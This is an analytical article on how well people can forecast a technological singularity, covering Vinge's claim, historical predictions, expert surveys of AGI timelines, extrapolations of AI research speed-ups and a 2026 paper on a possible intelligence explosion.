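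According to Astral Codex Ten, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two sceptics about near-term superintelligence, predicted that AI would never do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. Weather forecasts similarly become useless after about 15 days because the atmosphere is chaotic. If AI levels off at the human standard, the limit on foresight lies mainly in the world and greater intelligence will not extend it far, but continued improvement would mean that people had been missing predictable patterns.

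The Cup did not cleanly measure hybrid intelligence, because its human entrants were probably already hybrids of unknown strength. Many human forecasters use AI for research, and one at the start-up Mantic told Hindustan Times that he treats his company's system as another professional colleague. A proper test would give the same questions to people alone, AI alone and the two together.

It also did not test the kind of forecasts that a singularity would require. Results on four-month questions reveal little about forecasts over years or decades. About a year before the November article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, and the systems did markedly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten also asked two systems how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United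 States would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave between 5% and 10%. These estimates were similar, but the first system's explanation referred to a future "without transformative AI acceleration", so it had set aside the possibility of a singularity.

Better tools let people forecast further ahead in a world that changes at roughly today's pace, but their record would be a weaker guide to their accuracy around a singularity. If change came ten times faster, a four-month forecast would have to cover as much change as a 40-month forecast does now, and nobody has tested these systems over that much change. They would also be forecasting successors more capable than themselves, which would put them in the club player's position.

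### What is left of the four questions

Vinge's wall does not prevent us from forecasting whether a singularity will happen, because that depends on what people decide and on how strongly AI speeds up AI research. We can study both before any superhuman system exists. The evidence is poor at present, but for ordinary reasons unrelated to the wall.

People can forecast when the first superhuman system will arrive in the same way they forecast other technologies, but they should widen their range towards earlier dates because past forecasts have repeatedly underestimated progress. Dates for later events are less reliable because they depend on research that the superhuman system would do.

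The thesis that human foresight ends at superhuman intelligence does not rule out forecasting how long the early stages of the transition will take, since they depend on quantities that laboratories can measure. The length of the later stages depends on how hard the remaining ideas are to find, which nobody can know until someone has looked. A forecaster can still set a minimum from the slowest step that AI cannot avoid, such as building a chip factory or waiting for an experiment, but that minimum could be wrong if AI finds a way around the step.

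Vinge's claim that human foresight ends at superhuman intelligence is closest to being right about what will follow it. People can rule out what physics forbids and can make conditional forecasts, such as "if a superhuman system has this goal, it will probably achieve it". They cannot foresee what will be discovered or what living with those discoveries would be like. If they also do not know the goals of the most capable systems, and competition does not shape those goals predictably, they may be able to predict little beyond physical limits.

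## How dated forecasts of the singularity have fared

In 1909, the American historian Henry Adams predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that he started with the rate at which coal production doubled, then extended the pattern to technology in general and finally to human thought. His date has passed, and the prediction did not come true. Later forecasters have mostly predicted when machines would match or surpass human intelligence, and some of those dates have passed too.

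### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | People will more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | End of 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | Within thirty years, people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Nobody can tell yet |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence will arrive neither before 2005 nor after 2030 | 2005 and 2030 | First half right, second half open |
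| Kurzweil, 2005 | Machines will match human intelligence | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Machine intelligence created in one year will be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005 | 2045 | Open |

Good's failed forecast is hard to judge because he gave no numerical probability. A forecaster who gives 51% to many separate events should be wrong about nearly half of them, so one failure at 51% would be only weak evidence of bad forecasting, while one at 95% would be a serious mistake.

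Vinge was right that superhuman intelligence would not arrive before 2005, but few people expected it to. His claim that the means of creating it would exist by 2023 is almost impossible to score. If someone builds a superhuman system in 2029 that could have run on the computers of 2023, he was arguably right, even though nobody would have known it in 2023.

Kurzweil made his 2029 prediction easier to check by betting the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a strict Turing test by then. In this test, judges question a computer and several people at length and try to tell which is which. Without agreed rules, people can still argue after the predicted date about whether the event occurred. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The poll defined artificial general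 intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The researchers, a small sample, disagreed about whether AGI already existed: about 22% thought it did, 24% expected it within two years, and 4% thought it impossible.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of these, 95 gave a usable date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the forecast. Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence for the popular theory that forecasters tend to place AI just before the end of their own lives. They also reported that experts gave much the same dates as non-experts.

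That last finding rested on an error. In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts noticed that the two men had misread a column in their spreadsheet. They thought it recorded whether the predictor was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. They agreed with her correction. When AI Impacts sorted the predictors by occupation, researchers who worked on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. Knowledge could explain this, but so could self-selection, because someone who thinks general AI is near has more reason to work on it.

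The correction removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference to the dates. It does not show that experts' dates are more accurate, since most of the predicted years were still in the future.

### What the current dates refer to

AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists every month. It also questions superforecasters. Metaculus combines the forecasts of anyone who joins its website. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, publishes its own researchers' judgements. The most recent, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), are about when an automated coder will arrive.

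| Source and date of the answers | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | For any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
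| Metaculus, July 2026 | One "weakly general" system passes a set of tests that includes a conversation, a school exam and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One general system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Futures, August 2026 | The leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |

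The largest gap in the table is between two questions in one survey. An AI system that can do every task better than human workers should also be able to do every occupation, yet the researchers surveyed put the occupation milestone 56 years later. Slow adoption cannot explain this, because both definitions concern what machines could do, not whether employers would buy them. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large, though the way the questions were worded and asked probably contributes. People may picture a single clever system when they read about tasks, but particular workers, such as surgeons, priests and plumbers, when they read about occupations.

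AI Impacts also asks some people for the year by which an event has, say, a 50% chance of happening, and others for the chance that it happens by a certain year. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), such changes in framing can substantially change the results of expert surveys.

Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning survey answers into a single date means fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves. Both steps involve judgement. Suppose one researcher gives AI a 50% chance by 2030 and 90% by 2040, while another gives it 10% by 2040 and 50% by 2070. The average of their 50% dates is 2050, but averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance by 2040.

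The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 for AGI depends on a condition that is easy to leave out when quoting it. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100, and 2050 is the median date only if that happens. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore closer to 40% (80% × 50%).

Some of the spread remains even when forecasters use the same definitions and conditions. The three AI Futures researchers answered the same question with the same model, yet their median dates differed by more than two years. The dates by which they were 90% sure of an automated coder differed by four decades, from April 2030 for Kokotajlo to October 2070 for Lifland.

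For the latest round of its survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at conferences. The answers were 21 months old when the results came out in September 2026, so they predate most of the progress in automated AI research. There have been four rounds, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The date for a 50% chance of AI that can do every task was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. It therefore moved 19 years earlier between the first round and the last, and the wait shrank from 45 years to 18. If AI were always a fixed number of years away, the date would have moved eight years later.

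### Short-range forecasts

Few of the dates forecast for human-level AI have passed, but many shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts about four results that AI has since achieved: three on benchmarks and a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters gave these results a probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. For the gold medal, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

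Experts in the panel's 2025 survey disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Problem by 2040. A quarter gave it at least an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a result on one of these problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

AI 2027 erred in the other direction at first. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding and then AI research in 2027. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues compared it with events and judged that progress was 70 to 90% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a development predicted for two years after publication would take 27 to 34 months. This is a good result for such a detailed scenario, although the people who assessed it had helped to write it.

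The year in the title of *AI 2027* was not its authors' median forecast at publication. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* describes 2027 as the year they thought most likely, and quotes Kokotajlo saying that their timelines were already longer by then. The most likely year can still have a low probability. If 2027 has a 15% chance and no other year has more than 10%, 2027 is the best single guess but will probably be wrong.

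Their dates have moved a long way in both directions. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports that an update in December 2025 put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, said then that many others had also moved their dates later as they saw how uneven AI's performance was. Eight months later, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was November 2027.

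### Whether a good trend forecast gives a good date

A forecaster can predict a trend exactly and still get the date wrong, because the date also depends on how far the trend has to go. Suppose the METR time horizon doubles every four months from 16 hours in the spring of 2026. It would then reach a month of human work in mid-2027 and ten years of work in the autumn of 2029. If nobody knows which of these an automated coder needs, the date is uncertain by more than two years even when the trend is known. Lifland and colleagues are not sure that any finite time horizon would be enough.

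For this reason they now prefer to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In the simple version of their model, the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028.

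The endpoint is better defined here, but the starting point is uncertain. If the present uplift were 1.2, at the top of the range in a METR experiment, the same calculation would give May 2029. METR thought its figure was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the uplift had been 2 but doubled every three and a half months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest after a correction, the date would be November 2027.

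None of these dates is for the singularity, which would also require an automated coder to speed up the rest of AI research and that research to change the world outside the laboratory. Murray expects the "enormous inertia" of the real world to delay complete social change. Adams and Good expected transformation too soon, while the forecasters of 2022 expected benchmark results too late. Forecasters can make both errors at once, so moving every date earlier because of the benchmarks may improve forecasts of benchmark results but make forecasts of transformation worse.

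Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society are mostly disagreeing about history. The two sides differ on whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether long technological trends continue. More data on AI models will not settle these questions quickly. But the argument is weaker for the early steps of a transformation, such as whether AI speeds up AI research, because researchers can measure those.

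### The September 2026 paper

On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. They included Alan Chan, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, notes that they wrote in a personal capacity. Some of them, however, work for companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

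AI already does a growing share of AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI. Some "tentative extrapolations" suggest that by mid-2028 it could automate research projects that take months. The authors think preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback from an AI workforce equal to millions of researchers could overcome diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard to automate. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) describes one of their scenarios, in which a year of advances takes a few weeks.

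The date in this argument applies to research projects, not to the explosion. It is easy to reproduce, since the four-month trend puts the time horizon at six months of human work in the spring of 2028. But AI would then succeed on only half of such projects, and METR's tasks are tidier than most research, so a company that needed reliable results would have to wait longer.

According to Olson, the authors call an intelligence explosion far from certain and accept that limited computing power, work that is hard to automate, diminishing returns and lengthy training runs could prevent many of their scenarios. They want governments to act anyway, because an explosion would leave little time to respond once it began. The recommendations in GovAI's summary are auditors inside AI companies, compulsory reports on automation and the pace of progress, and the option of a speed limit on capabilities.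 This part of the case does not need a precise date, because even a modest chance of an explosion by 2028 would justify collecting the data.

Sceptics question whether current methods can lead to human-level intelligence more than they question the forecasters' calculations. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said in September that large language models are not a viable path to it. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of the researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19% thought current methods were certainly enough. If the sceptics are right, the extrapolated trends could flatten before AI can do the most important research. But 26% thought AI already contributed to its own improvement with reduced human involvement, which suggests that the answers to this poll too depended on how people read the definitions.

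### November's change of mind

METR's report of 5 November, which found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, led several forecasters to change their dates. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define such a researcher roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers without any AI, though mixed teams could still do better than either. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

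The forecasters calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, which put this speed-up five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of their model had implied a less than 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

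METR's estimate is too uncertain to support a precise revision. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.24, which could remove the five-month lead. Infobae says METR's figure could also prove too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying METR thinks AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

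Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date came from running their old model and keeping only the runs that matched the new speed-up. This discards more than 96% of the runs in Kokotajlo's version and relies on the few in which AI improved very quickly. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later because the growth since then looked less steep. Several of the simpler methods extend trends in Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

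The condition about deliberate slowdowns matters too. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump opposed it. Suppose a forecaster thinks a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if there is no slowdown, and a 25% chance that a slowdown will rule it out. Her overall forecast is 45%, which is 75% of 60%. If the slowdown happens, nobody can score the 60% forecast, because its condition was not met.

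### What a forecast has to state

A usable version of the November forecast might read: "If no company or government deliberately slows AI development, there is a 60% chance that by 31 December 2027 some AI company could make more research progress with AI alone than with the best human researchers and no AI, as judged by METR."

This forecast includes an event, a date, a probability, a condition and a judge. The judge needs a method agreed in advance, such as a trial in which AI systems and people work separately on the same research problems with the same computing power. If the forecaster means a mixed team of people and AI, she has to say so, because that team could pass the test earlier.

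She should also give the chance that the condition holds, and the dates by which she is 10% and 90% sure, since two people can share a median and differ by decades on the 90% date. If her date comes from a trend, she has to name the level the trend must reach and say why she chose that level. To forecast a singularity, she would also have to say how long the change from automated research to a transformed society would take.

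Finally, the forecast needs an earlier prediction that people can check before its deadline. She might expect AI to be speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of at least 2.5 by mid-2027, and say in advance how far she would lower her 60% if METR still measured a factor of 1.7.
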